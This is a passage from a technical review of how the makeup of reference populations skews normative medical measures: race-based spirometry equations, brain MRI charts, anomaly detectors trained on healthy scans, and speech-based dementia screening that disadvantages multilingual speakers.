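Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues (2025), in *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, found that equations fitted the results of 3,771 patients with normal spirometry better when they included race. They also reported that 45% of the Black patients diagnosed with obstruction using a race-neutral equation were false positives. But they counted a diagnosis as false whenever the race-specific equation gave a different result, which assumes that the race-specific equation is right. Its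 better fit doesn't show that it is right either, since an equation that includes race will fit a difference caused by deprivation just as well as a harmless one.

Only one of the outcome studies in the review by Marciniuk and colleagues supports separate norms. In it, Miller and Cooper found that adjusting gas transfer for ethnicity improved predictions of survival, although only about 10% of their patients had non-European ancestry. The gas-transfer equation now in use makes no such adjustment.

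Both positions leave out a third possibility, that a person has no lung disease but has lower lung function because of other harmful influences. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* estimates that the GLI equation for white people would class almost 40% of African American adults as having reduced lung function, and suggests that this explanation applies to many of them. A separate norm would hide the harm to these people, but a common norm might send them for tests and treatment that could not help.

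GLI Global also flags healthy older people of every background as abnormal. Graham and colleagues trace this to its weights, which balance the four groups overall but not at each age. The oldest volunteers were mostly European, the group with the largest lungs, so the equation's predictions are too high for old people. At average height, it predicts a higher FVC for women over 78 and men over 91 than any of the four separate equations does. This may explain why 22 white patients in the Boston records went from normal to abnormal when nearly all the other changes among white patients went the opposite way. Nineteen of the 22 were men, and their average age was 88. Graham and colleagues recommend an older GLI equation that takes a simple average of the four predictions and also doesn't require race.

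### Jobs, surgery and compensation

A lower score can help or harm the same person. Vyas and colleagues list surgery, employment and insurance coverage among the decisions that depend on the score. A Black worker whose score falls may find it easier to prove that dust at work damaged his lungs, but harder to get another job that requires a minimum score. A patient with lung disease might qualify for a transplant referral sooner, while one with lung cancer might be refused an operation as too risky. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments* describes changes to the American Medical Association's guide for rating impairment, which often determines disability payments. The researchers behind those changes warn against relying too heavily on cut-offs.

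Most lung specialists support the new equations. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, a US survey, 64% preferred race-neutral equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones. But *From Recommendation to Reality* reports that only half of surveyed clinicians could correctly answer two questions about how the change would affect results.

If employers keep their old cut-offs while laboratories change the equation, some healthy Black applicants could again lose jobs for the reason that led to the 0.85 factor in the 1970s. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), who helped to develop GLI Global, accept that shared genetic and environmental factors may explain some of the differences between populations. They want doctors to re-examine decisions that depend on a fixed threshold, whichever equation produces the score.

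## Brain charts: deviation scores that partly measure race and ancestry

A brain chart is a normative model of measurements from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. Researchers in psychiatry and neurology use it to see whether a person's brain is unusual for their age and sex. The researchers who built the lung equations knew their volunteers' race, but many of the studies behind brain charts either never recorded it or never shared it.

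### From a scan to a deviation score

One common measurement is the thickness of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which thins with age and thins further in Alzheimer's disease. Software traces the inner and outer edges of the cortex on the scan and reports an average thickness for each of 148 regions. The modeller fits a separate model to each region. It predicts thickness from age, sex and scanning site, because different scanners can give different values for similar brains. The effect of age follows a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The deviation score in a given region is then

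Z = (y − ŷ) / √(σ² + σ\*²)

where y is the person's measured thickness and ŷ is the thickness predicted for someone of the same age and sex at the same site. The noise variance σ² describes how much such people differ from one another. The second variance, σ\*², is the uncertainty in the prediction itself, which grows where the reference population is thin. Modellers also transform lopsided measurements into a bell curve before they compute the score.

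Suppose a model predicts a thickness of 2.50 mm for a woman of 70, with σ = 0.12 and σ\* = 0.05. The denominator is 0.13, so a measured thickness of 2.24 mm scores −2. If the reference population had fewer 70-year-olds, σ\* might be 0.09, and the same measurement would score only −1.7. The formula therefore partly adjusts for scarce ages, but not for a scarce group whose membership isn't a predictor. If the model leaves out race, σ\* is the same for a Black woman of 70 as for a white one, however few Black people the reference population contains.

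### Scores with and without race in the model

Rutherford and colleagues, who imagined the two cancer patients John and Jim, tested whether this matters in practice. They took a freely available model already fitted to about 58,000 people, most of them of unrecorded race, and applied it to people who had reported their race in two datasets. Participants were about 29 on average in the Human Connectome Project (HCP) and about 63 in UK Biobank.

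They also trained two new models on each dataset, one with race as a predictor and one without. They kept most Black and Asian participants out of training so that there would be enough for testing. The HCP training set of 710 people was 5% Black and 2% Asian, and the UK Biobank set of 29,553 was 0.2% Black and 0.2% Asian. They compared the groups' average scores for each brain region. The table gives the share of regions with a statistically significant difference.

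| Comparison | Pre-trained model | New model without race | New model with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCP, white and Black | 55% | 51% | 5% |
| HCP, white and Asian | 40% | 49% | 9% |
| UK Biobank, white and Black | 45% | 37% | 7% |
| UK Biobank, white and Asian | 17% | 25% | 19% |

Under all three models, white participants averaged close to zero across the whole brain. Under the two models without race, Black participants mostly averaged below zero, except in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Scores below zero mean that the cortex was thinner than the model predicted. Adding race removed most of these differences, though not for Asian participants in UK Biobank. The last two columns are the fairest comparison because those two models shared training and test sets, while the pre-trained model had a different test set.

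These percentages count regions, and a difference in a region's average need not lead to many more flagged people. Rutherford and colleagues also counted extreme scores, meaning those beyond 2 in either direction, and found fairly similar numbers across the HCP groups with the pre-trained model. Small shifts in the averages could explain both results. The test of averages had about 80 Black and 420 white participants, so a gap of 0.3 standard deviations could reach statistical significance, yet it would raise the share of healthy people flagged only from 4.6% to 5.5%. In the UK Biobank, by contrast, Asian participants had more extreme scores than the other groups under all three models, and Black participants had the most under the pre-trained one.

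Small shifts can still add up over 148 regions. Rutherford and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict race fairly well from all of a person's scores. In HCP, the AUROC averaged over the three groups was 0.86 with scores from the pre-trained model, 0.81 with the new model without race and 0.85 with the new model with race. The UK Biobank figures were 0.83, 0.73 and 0.77. Adding race to the new model evened out most of the group averages but made race slightly easier to predict than it was with the new model without race.

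The small training groups may explain this result. For Asian participants in HCP, adding race raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95. The Asian average for each region came from only about 14 people, so each average was probably off by about a quarter of a standard deviation. These errors would shift every Asian participant's scores in the same way, and a classifier could detect the pattern across regions even though few individual regions differed significantly. For Black participants, whose averages came from about 36 people, the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81.

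Even after the model included race, the residuals (the gaps between measured and predicted thickness, before scaling) still differed between white participants and each of the other groups in 51–55% of regions. The residuals were often larger for white participants, and Rutherford and colleagues suggest that this may be because the sample included more white participants. Sample size does not fully explain this, since a larger sample makes a difference easier to detect but not bigger. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that their simple adjustment for race cannot capture how the groups differ, and that current datasets include too few Black and Asian people to estimate a better norm.

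### Anatomy, scanners and living conditions

Rutherford and colleagues say these differences "cannot be interpreted biologically". They argue that race is a social category that stands in for a mixture of ancestry, income, racism and environment, most of which the datasets don't record. The study's thickness values also depended on a standard template averaged from the brains of 129 white people, 15 Asian people and one person of mixed race. Fitting other people's brains to this template could create differences or hide them.

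Scanners are another possible cause, because hospitals with different machines may also serve different populations. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) tried to separate scanner effects from anatomy by splitting each scan into an image of the anatomy and a numerical summary of the contrast, which depends mainly on the scanner and its settings. They then trained models to tell Black participants from white ones using the full scan, the anatomy alone or the contrast alone. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of each group classified correctly, averaged across the two groups, so guessing gives 0.5.

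With three datasets combined, the models scored 0.91 from the full scans, 0.93 from anatomy alone and 0.68 from contrast alone. When Avci and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, it scored 0.82 to 0.99 from anatomy but 0.50 to 0.70 from contrast, with four of the six contrast results at or near chance. Anatomy and contrast were not completely separated, since a model could still identify the scanner group from the anatomy images 42.5% of the time, against 6.7% by chance. Even so, most of the information about race seems to lie in the anatomy, and correcting for scanners would not remove it.

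Ancestry may not be the cause, because a person's anatomy can also reflect illness, stress or a poor diet in childhood. As with the lung tests, the brain scans can't show whether a separate norm would correct an error or hide harm.

### A separate chart for China

Chinese researchers have built a new reference population, which goes further than adding a variable. The largest earlier brain chart covered just over 100,000 people, of whom fewer than 3,000 came from China, all from two cities. In *Population-specific brain charts reveal Chinese-Western differences in neurodevelopmental trajectories*, Sun, Qin and colleagues (2025) used scans of 43,037 healthy people aged 0 to 100 from 384 Chinese sites. They compared their chart with one built from 56,339 people in eight Western countries, after excluding anyone in the Western group who identified as Chinese or Asian.

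For most of the 296 measurements in the two charts, the curves have a similar shape, rising to a peak and then falling, but the peaks come at different ages. In the Chinese chart, the volume of the cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, peaks at 13.4 years. This and several other whole-brain measurements peak 0.9 to 1.7 years later than in the Western chart, while the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, peaks 3.6 years earlier. A second Chinese reference, *Charting brain morphology in international healthy and neurological populations* (2025), is based on 24,061 volunteers and reports delays of 1.2 to 8.9 years in reaching peaks.

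Both projects found that many peaks come later in China, but their estimates of how much later differ. When Sun and colleagues repeated their analysis with only Han Chinese and white participants, the differences in peak age correlated at 0.66 with the original ones, the weakest result of their six checks. They also used a single scan from each person, so their curves mix the effects of ageing with differences between generations. A Chinese 80-year-old and a British one probably grew up in very different conditions, which could explain some of the gap between the charts.

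Sun and colleagues tested which chart suits Chinese people better by using each to predict the measurements of 1,368 healthy Chinese people they had set aside. The Chinese chart was more accurate overall. It improved accuracy by at least 10% for 41 of the 296 measurements and by at least 5% for 94, but the choice of chart made little difference for the remaining two-thirds or so. The largest gains, over 20%, were in predicting the thickness of regions that handle movement and touch, and of some neighbouring regions.

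This was a fairly demanding test because the researchers had first added 1,223 healthy Chinese people from the same hospitals to the Western chart. The chart's adjustment for scanning site could then remove much of any constant difference between Chinese and Western brains, along with differences between scanners. The remaining errors probably came from the shape of the age curves or the spread around them, which a simple site adjustment would not correct.

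Sun and colleagues also scored patients with both charts and counted the measurements more than 2.6 standard deviations from normal. Among 399 patients with Alzheimer's disease, the Chinese chart gave more of these extreme deviations. The difference averaged 0.58 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. The Western chart gave fewer extreme deviations than the Chinese chart in 82 measurements and more in 28. The differences were much smaller for schizophrenia (0.14 standard deviations, 691 patients) and depression (0.06 standard deviations, 1,492 patients).

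The Chinese chart's better predictions for healthy people are stronger evidence in its favour than its higher counts. The paper treats the higher counts as a sign that the chart is more sensitive, but a chart with narrower limits would also flag more patients.

A separate chart may also be unnecessary if the common one is broad enough. Ge (2026), in *Empirical validation of race-neutral normative brain morphometry models across ethnoracially diverse populations*, tested models that do not use race on more than 4,800 healthy people from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas. The results support using the models across these groups. In a separate sample, the models performed about as well as one made specifically for that population.

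This conflicts less with the Chinese findings than it seems to. Sun and colleagues compared the Chinese chart with one that deliberately left Asian people out, while Ge tested models built from a more varied reference population. *Normative modelling of brain morphometry across the lifespan with CentileBrain* describes that population as 37,407 people from Europe, Australia, the United States, South Africa and East Asia. The models also use a person's whole-brain measurements to predict each region. If a group's cortex is slightly thinner everywhere, the predictions fall too, so the regional scores change little. For the same reason, a disease that thinned the whole cortex evenly would be harder to detect.

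### How the size and mix of the sample change the scores

Researchers can test how the makeup of a reference population affects deviation scores by removing people from a large sample and watching the scores change. This is easier to do for age and sex than for race, because the datasets contain so few people from some racial groups. Elleaume, Hebling Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling*, used this method with 692 healthy Americans aged 45 to 82. They drew smaller reference populations of 5 to 600 people, some with the original mix of ages and others with too many younger or older people. They then scored the same 174 healthy people and 167 Alzheimer's patients against each one and compared the results with those from the full reference population.

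Reference populations with too many younger people did the most harm. They made the expected thickness and volume too high for older people, so ordinary ageing looked like disease. The number of flagged regions rose among healthy people and even more among the patients. All these models included age as a predictor, but their curves were unreliable at older ages because they were fitted to few old people. Larger samples reduced the error only slowly. Reference populations with too many older people had a smaller effect, mostly on young people's scores.

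Sex imbalance mattered much less. Even with ten women for every man, or the reverse, the errors grew only slightly, and they tended to be larger for the underrepresented sex. Elleaume and colleagues suggest that sex is easier to model because it has only two values here, while the effect of age has to be estimated along a curve.

With a representative mix of people, the first 200 or so brought most of the improvement, but the number needed depends on the purpose. Fifteen healthy people were enough for a classifier using the scores to separate patients from healthy people as well as it could with the full reference population (AUROC 0.86), but far too few to set a threshold. In one example with 25 people, the model flagged the left hippocampus, a region important for memory, in 8.4% of the patients, compared with 30.5% under the full model.

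Many research groups cannot scan 200 healthy people, so they take a model fitted to a large dataset and adjust it with a few local scans. Elleaume and colleagues started with a model fitted to 42,747 people in UK Biobank and found that adjusting it with about 50 local people gave as good a fit as using 200 local people alone. But the two approaches did not flag the same patients, even when both used all 692 local people.

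| Region | Patients flagged, local model | Patients flagged, adjusted UK Biobank model |
|---|---|---|
| Left hippocampus | 30.5% | 17.4% |
| Right hippocampus | 22.2% | 15.0% |
| Left amygdala | 28.1% | 15.0% |
| Right amygdala | 23.4% | 11.4% |

The adjustment moves the average to match the local scans but leaves the spread as it was in UK Biobank. That could explain the gap, since a wider spread makes the same shrinkage look less extreme. A researcher who checked only how well the models fitted healthy people would not have known that one would flag about half as many patients in some regions.

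The figure of 200 is specific to older adults at one site. In the CentileBrain work, which covers ages 3 to 90 and 87 datasets, performance levelled off only above 3,000 people. Neither number can be applied to race. Most of the people Elleaume and colleagues studied had European ancestry, so even the full reference population could not show how the scores would behave for people of other ancestries.

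### "Normative" as a statistical term

Rutherford, Barkema and colleagues (2023), who build these models, say in *Evidence for embracing normative modeling* that they use "normative" only in a statistical sense, to mean typical of a population. They do not assume that a large deviation is unhealthy, and say it could even be a useful adaptation. They also accept that their reference population probably contains too many people of European ancestry, which they call a major limitation. In *From early to contemporary normative modeling*, a review of similar models for brain activity, Mallus, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that a deviation is not a diagnosis and that doctors should interpret it only alongside a full clinical examination.

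The 2023 paper also gives good reasons to use deviation scores. In two studies of schizophrenia with 213 participants, a classifier using cortical thickness scores separated patients from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.87. It did no better than chance with the original measurements after an ordinary correction for age, sex and site. The two groups' average scores differed significantly in 117 of 187 regions, while their corrected measurements differed significantly in none.

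This defence is right about what a score means, but researchers use the scores to draw conclusions about illness. Suppose a study has a larger share of Black people among its patients than among its healthy volunteers. If the chart gives Black people lower scores, the patients would appear to have a thinner cortex even if the illness had no effect on the brain. Calling the scores statistical would not prevent this mistake. The researchers would have to match the two groups by race or compare patients with healthy people of the same race, and they can do neither if nobody recorded race.

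Fang, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Bioethical and critical consciousness in clinical translational neuroscience*, note that nobody has settled how large a deviation in an individual patient's score should cause concern, whether that size should vary between groups, or what a doctor should do next. The studies described here have used cut-offs of 1.96, 2 and 2.6. Researchers could check the limits for blood counts against infection records. Rutherford and colleagues had no such follow-up of their HCP and UK Biobank participants, so their results cannot show whether Black people with low scores were any less healthy than those with average scores.

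## Medical images: detectors trained only on healthy scans

A brain chart reduces each scan to a few hundred measurements before comparing it with the norm. Other anomaly detectors analyse the image itself and can mark areas that look abnormal. Developers train them only on healthy scans, which hospitals produce every day, so nobody has to outline tumours by hand. Such a detector might also catch diseases too rare to have a training set. Its main use would be to help radiologists decide which scans to read first.

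### Rebuild the scan, or find its nearest match

The commoner design for brain scans is reconstruction, often with an autoencoder like the one described earlier. Its encoder compresses the scan x into a shorter code, and its decoder turns the code back into a picture, x̂. During training on healthy scans, the software adjusts both parts until x̂ closely matches x. The code has no room for every detail, so the decoder fills in the rest with whatever healthy scans have in common. If a new scan contains a tumour, the decoder should draw ordinary tissue in its place. The detector then takes the difference at each point,

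r = |x − x̂|

and flags the points where r exceeds the threshold. The average of r over the whole scan can serve as the patient's deviation score. Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, reviewed 33 studies that mostly work this way. The newer ones often use diffusion models, which add random noise to the scan and then remove it step by step, moving the picture towards healthy anatomy.

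Some healthy tissue is always hard to reconstruct, so the raw difference between a scan and its reconstruction can be large even where nothing is wrong. *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) therefore converts each difference into a z-score, using the mean and standard deviation of the differences in a separate set of healthy scans. The detector then has two reference populations, the training scans and this separate set, and a group could be missing from either.

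The other design compares features. A neural network, usually one already trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, turns each small patch of the scan into a list of numbers describing its edges and textures. The detector stores these lists from healthy scans. The deviation score for each patch of a new scan is the distance between its list and the closest stored one. *Beyond Outlier Rejection* (2026) applies this method to MRI scans of the uterus and the fetal brain. For each distance, it calculates the share of patches from ten other healthy people with a distance at least as large, so those ten people determine which distances count as unusual. Some detectors combine the two designs by reconstructing the features instead of the picture.

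Unfamiliar healthy anatomy can score high in both designs. The ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, widen with age. A decoder trained mostly on young adults will tend to draw them too narrow, and the detector flags the rim of fluid left over. A feature store built from the same young adults has few patches that resemble the edge of a wide ventricle, so even the closest entry is far away. Alzheimer's disease also widens the ventricles. The detector in *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2023) drew them narrower in Alzheimer's patients and correctly highlighted the difference. Highlighting the same difference in a healthy old person would be a baseline-norm error.

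Developers can give the decoder a larger code so it can reproduce a wider range of anatomy. But it may then reproduce tumours too, which makes r small where it should be large. Mahé and colleagues call this the reconstruction paradox, and it means that more accurate reconstructions do not guarantee better detection.

### A measure that exposes the false alarms

Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, tested how the make-up of the training set affects a detector's performance on each group. They used about 700,000 images from three public collections of chest X-rays, from hospitals in Boston, Bethesda and Stanford. They trained detectors only on images labelled as free of disease, and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of images fixed. In separate experiments, they varied the balance between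 men and women, between people aged up to 31 and people aged 61 or over, and, in the Boston collection, between Black and white patients.

The test images were half healthy and half diseased, with equal numbers from each group. Meissen and colleagues repeated each mix ten times with two types of detector, training 1,560 models in total. The main detector reconstructs features.

To compare the groups, they introduced the subgroup AUROC. For every threshold t, it combines the sensitivity over everyone with the false positive rate within one group, s:

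subgroup AUROC(s) = ∫₀¹ TPR(FPRₛ⁻¹(x)) dx

Here TPR(t) is the share of all diseased images that score above t, and FPRₛ(t) is the share of group s's healthy images that do. FPRₛ⁻¹(x) is the threshold at which the group's false positive rate equals x. The result is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image, from any group, scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy image from group s.

The ordinary AUROC, calculated separately for each group, compares a group's diseased images only with its own healthy ones. It therefore misses a shift in the whole group's scores, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose disease raises the score by one standard deviation, and the detector also adds half a standard deviation to everyone in an unfamiliar group, healthy or ill. The ordinary AUROC is 0.76 in both groups, but if each group makes up half of the patients, the subgroup AUROC is 0.81 for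 the familiar group and 0.70 for the unfamiliar one.

Meissen and colleagues found that, in the Bethesda collection, a group's deviation scores rose as its share of the training images shrank. Its false positive rate at the threshold that caught 95% of all disease also rose. The ordinary AUROC did not show this pattern, and adding men or older people to the training set left the AUROC unchanged or lower for every group.

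The subgroup AUROC pools sensitivity over everyone, so it cannot show whether the detector misses disease in a particular group. In the example, the unfamiliar group's ill members also have the extra half standard deviation added to their scores, so a common threshold catches more of them. A low subgroup AUROC is a sign of false alarms, and researchers have to check separately for missed disease.

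### A straight line, and a gap that equal shares did not close

Each group's subgroup AUROC rose almost linearly with the group's share of the training images. The correlation was 0.98 in the experiments on sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. Going from no women to only women in the training images raised the subgroup AUROC for women by about 0.09 on average, and the corresponding gain for men was 0.05. The gains for age were 0.07 for young people and 0.04 for older people.

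The lines were so straight that the results at 0% and 100% predicted those for the mixes in between, with an average error of about 0.006 or less. Meissen and colleagues call these relationships "fairness laws". The name is strong for a pattern found in one kind of image with two detectors, but the pattern held in all three collections.

Training on equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal results for the two groups. In the Bethesda collection, an equal mix gave a subgroup AUROC of 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. At the average slopes, replacing all the men with women would close only about 0.07 of that 0.11 gap. The most even result in that collection came from a training set with no men. In the Boston collection, the most even result came from a training set that was 80% women, and in the Stanford collection from one that was 70% women.

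The pattern for age was less consistent. When older and young people made up equal shares of the training data, the detectors did better on older people in two collections but worse in Boston, where they scored 0.63 for older people and 0.73 for young people. Scores for Black and white patients did not differ significantly at equal shares, and the score for white patients depended only weakly on their share.

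Scarcity therefore explains only part of the differences. Some groups may be harder to learn because their healthy anatomy varies more, like the wider group in the earlier worked example. Faulty labels could also contribute. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and Meissen and colleagues note that such labels are least reliable for the oldest patients. If the labels missed disease in some "healthy" test images, the detector may be right to flag them.

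When Meissen and colleagues trained detectors on the Boston hospital's own mix of patients, the gaps were larger for people who belonged to two disadvantaged groups. The gap between men and women was 0.042 among the young and 0.085 among the old. The gap between young and old was 0.068 among men and 0.112 among women. The gap between young men and old women was therefore about 0.15, more than the 0.11 obtained by adding the sex gap among the young to the age gap among men.

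The average age in that hospital's collection was 60, so older people were not rare in it, and their lower values probably had other causes as well. Black patients made up 17% of the collection, yet their value was about the same as white patients' overall and slightly lower when the researchers also divided patients by age or sex.

### Brain scans: men, older people and unfamiliar scanners

Bercea and colleagues trained a reconstruction detector on 434 brain scans, all from healthy white women and all taken on Siemens machines. The detector then produced larger reconstruction errors and more false alarms for healthy men than for healthy women. Men's errors were still larger when the comparison was limited to ages and brain sizes found in both sexes, so neither factor seems to explain the difference.

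Researchers often take their healthy scans from one source and their diseased scans from another, which can make test results misleading. The detector's AUROC was 0.87 when Bercea and colleagues compared men with Alzheimer's to healthy women, but it fell to 0.62 when they compared the same patients to healthy men. Much of the apparent success came from telling men from women. Even for white women scanned on Siemens machines, the AUROC was only 0.65.

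Bercea and colleagues' results for other groups are harder to interpret. They put more weight on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.65 for the original group to 0.15 for Black women. But random guessing gives a value equal to the share of ill people in the test, and that share also fell, from 52% to 13%. The AUROC, which does not depend on that share, fell only from 0.65 to 0.56, and even that drop is uncertain because the test included just 16 Black patients.

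Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*. They trained eight detectors on 2,976 healthy scans from people aged 6 to 89, taken on six scanners. They fixed one threshold for each detector and applied it to healthy people whose scans were not used in training. The table shows the average share of healthy voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) that each detector flagged. The figures for women and men come from 725 people in a study of ageing. The figures for scanners come from two other groups, of 92 and 139 people.

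| Detector | What it does | Women | Men | Familiar scanner | Weaker scanners, rare in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | Reconstructs the scan | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| ANDi | Reconstructs the scan | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.38% | 0.48% |
| IterMask | Reconstructs the scan | 0.33% | 0.49% | 1.7% | 16.0% |
| RIAD | Reconstructs the scan | 12.5% | 14.1% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| FAE | Reconstructs features | 0.60% | 1.05% | 0.22% | 1.44% |
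| UniAD | Reconstructs features | 3.2% | 5.0% | 0.66% | 1.12% |
| Reverse Distillation | Reconstructs features | 1.2% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| PatchCore | Matches stored features | 0.11% | 0.17% | 0.03% | 1.84% |

All eight detectors flagged more in men. One of them, FAE, is also the main detector in the chest X-ray experiments, where it raised more false alarms for women. Which sex is disadvantaged therefore depends on the organ and the training data as well as the detector.

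These rates are shares of voxels, so they do not measure how many healthy people a hospital would call back. A detector that marked one tiny spot in every scan would have a very low voxel rate but raise a false alarm for every patient.

Frotscher and colleagues report that the best detectors were among the least biased. They measured bias by dividing the gap between men's and women's rates of flagged voxels by the spread among individuals, which makes the gap look small when individuals vary widely. The ratio of men's rate to women's gives a different ranking. Disyre, the best detector overall, flagged 37% more voxels in men than in women, while RIAD, one of the weakest, flagged only 13% more. Men would still be much better off with Disyre, because it flags so few voxels.

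False alarms also rose with age in all eight detectors. The training set included older people, but probably few of them. More than a third of the scans came from a project that recruited only people aged 22 to 35, and about a fifth came from a study of children and adolescents. Some of the flagged voxels may also contain real damage, because small lesions in the brain's white matter are common in old age, even among people who feel well. Age had little effect on how accurately most of the detectors outlined tumours.

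The scanner mattered more than sex for several detectors. PatchCore flagged almost 60 times as many healthy voxels on the weaker scanners as on the one used in training. The people in these two datasets also differed, so the scanners may not account for the whole increase.

To separate scanner effects more cleanly, Frotscher and colleagues ran a second test comparing stroke patients with damage of similar size, some scanned on machines used in training and others on machines new to the detectors. For the largest strokes, most detectors that reconstruct the scan outlined the damage less accurately on the new machines, while those that use features were largely unaffected. PatchCore, which uses features, was therefore consistent at finding strokes across scanners, even though its false alarms in healthy people varied greatly.

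### More scans of the same kind add little

To test whether collecting more healthy scans would help, Frotscher and colleagues retrained the detectors on 92 scans, 3% of the original number. Most found disease about as well as before and raised about as many false alarms. UniAD changed on both measures, and IterMask's false alarms also changed. The comparison is of little use for PatchCore, because its store held scans from only 92 people even in the main experiment.

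Frotscher and colleagues' finding is compatible with the chest X-ray results. Meissen and colleagues kept the number of images fixed and changed who was in them, while Frotscher and colleagues mainly changed the number and counted false alarms on a familiar scanner. The Frotscher result suggests that more scans of the same kind add little, but it doesn't show whether scans from a missing group would help.

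The collections of healthy scans that researchers usually rely on offer limited variety, and Mahé and colleagues list their known biases. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and wealthier than average. IXI, a widely used set of scans from about 600 people, comes from three London hospitals, and another common set comes from a single site in Cambridge.

Githinji, Gul and colleagues (2026), in *In-batch Relational Features Enhance Precision in An Unsupervised Medical Anomaly Detection Task*, say that detectors still produce many false positives by confusing normal variation with disease. Their detector takes account of how each scan relates to the others processed in the same batch. This raised the AUROC for brain tumours by nearly 0.06, to 0.90, and larger batches worked better. The choice of scans for the batch could therefore affect the result, just as the choice of training scans does.

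### When disease enters the healthy set

Radiologists overlook some disease, so a collection of "healthy" hospital scans may contain a few tumours. Frotscher and colleagues criticise the practice of treating slices of a diseased brain as healthy if they show no visible damage, which is riskier because a tumour can press on tissue far from its edge. Mahé and colleagues found that 11 of the 33 studies drew their healthy training data from the same collection as their diseased test cases, and that many studies did not clearly report how they screened for disease.

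In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning*, Behrendt, Bengs and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by adding tumour scans to a training set of 600 healthy scans.

| Tumour scans in training | AUROC for detecting tumours |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93 |
| About 3% | 0.89 |
| About 6% | 0.84 |
| About 12% | 0.80 |

Roughly 20 tumour scans were enough to cause the first drop. The detector had begun to reproduce tumours along with healthy tissue, so the difference between the scan and its reconstruction shrank. Mahé and colleagues cite this experiment to show that the training set can shift a detector's baseline, and they say such shifts increase false positives in healthy tissue. That is true when a healthy group is missing from the training set, but contamination with tumours mainly causes the detector to miss them, because it reproduces them as if they were healthy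 tissue.

The experiment may overstate the effect, because all the tumour scans came from one collection and all the healthy scans from two others. From the added scans, the detector could have learned the general look of the tumour collection as well as that of tumours. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since sample reconstructions show that the detector reproduces the tumours themselves.

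Some detectors tolerate diseased images in their training set better than others. *Exploiting Structural Consistency of Chest Anatomy for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) found that, on chest X-rays, two detectors built on ready-made features kept their accuracy when trained with such images, while CutPaste became much less accurate. The paper's own detector, which predicts each patch from the eight around it, also stayed accurate. Diseased areas are often small, so they make up little of the training material, although a single diseased patch in a feature store could in principle hide every later case that resembles it.

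Behrendt and colleagues also tried to clean the training set automatically. Every five rounds of training, their software removed scans with unusually large reconstruction errors, on the assumption that these were diseased. Detection improved, most clearly when 6% or 12% of the scans had tumours. But at every setting the software discarded more healthy scans than diseased ones, and it seems to have removed some healthy brains because they were old. Cleaning a reference population this way can therefore remove the healthy people who are most important to include.

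## Speech and writing: accents, dialects and second languages read as faults

People in the early stages of dementia tend to repeat themselves, simplify their language and pause for longer. A short recording is much cheaper than a brain scan, so researchers are building software that screens for dementia by analysing speech. But people speaking a second language may also use simpler sentences or pause to search for a word. If the reference population includes few second-language speakers, the software could wrongly flag these habits as symptoms.

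### The Sheffield study

Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues looked for this error in CognoMemory, a screening tool that people can use at home (*False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, 2026). A virtual agent gives 14 spoken prompts. Some test memory, for instance by asking what has been in the news, while others ask the person to describe a picture or read aloud. Software transcribes the answers, and a classifier labels the person as healthy, having dementia, or having mild cognitive impairment, which leads to dementia in about half of cases.

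The study had 1,395 participants. The main training set was 974 people who spoke only English, of whom 768 were healthy, 150 had mild impairment and 56 had dementia. The other 421 were all healthy and formed six test groups. Two groups spoke only English, and the other four came from community centres in Sheffield and Bradford and spoke English alongside Somali, Chinese or South Asian languages.

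The training data included only a few multilingual speakers. To test the Somali group, for example, the researchers added four-fifths of its members to the training set, tested the classifier on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested the whole group. Each training set of some 1,000 people therefore included about 43 Somali speakers. All of them were healthy, so the classifier could even have learned to treat signs of a Somali background as signs of health.

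It still raised far more false alarms for Somali speakers than for people who spoke only English. The table gives the results for the most accurate classifiers, language models trained further on the transcripts.

| Healthy test group | People | Average age | Labelled mildly impaired | Labelled with dementia | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, younger | 163 | 48 | 8% | 4% | 12% |
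| English only, older | 56 | 83 | 11% | 5% | 16% |
| Somali | 54 | 41 | 25% | 12% | 37% |
| Chinese | 47 | 56 | 18% | 10% | 28% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 54 | 24% | 7% | 31% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 52 | 10% | 25% | 35% |

Together, the classifiers flagged about 67 of 202 multilingual people (33%) and 29 of 219 people who spoke only English (13%). The odds of a false alarm were 3.25 times as high for multilingual speakers (95% confidence interval 2.01 to 5.26). The rates for single groups of about 50 are much less certain. Age does not explain the gap, because the English-only group with an average age of 83 had fewer false alarms than any multilingual group.

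The tool also estimates a person's score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common 30-point test of memory and thinking. Its typical error was 1.5 points for people who spoke only English and 2.4 for multilingual people. Compared with using sound alone, the word-based features made the estimates more accurate for English-only speakers but hardly changed them for multilingual people.

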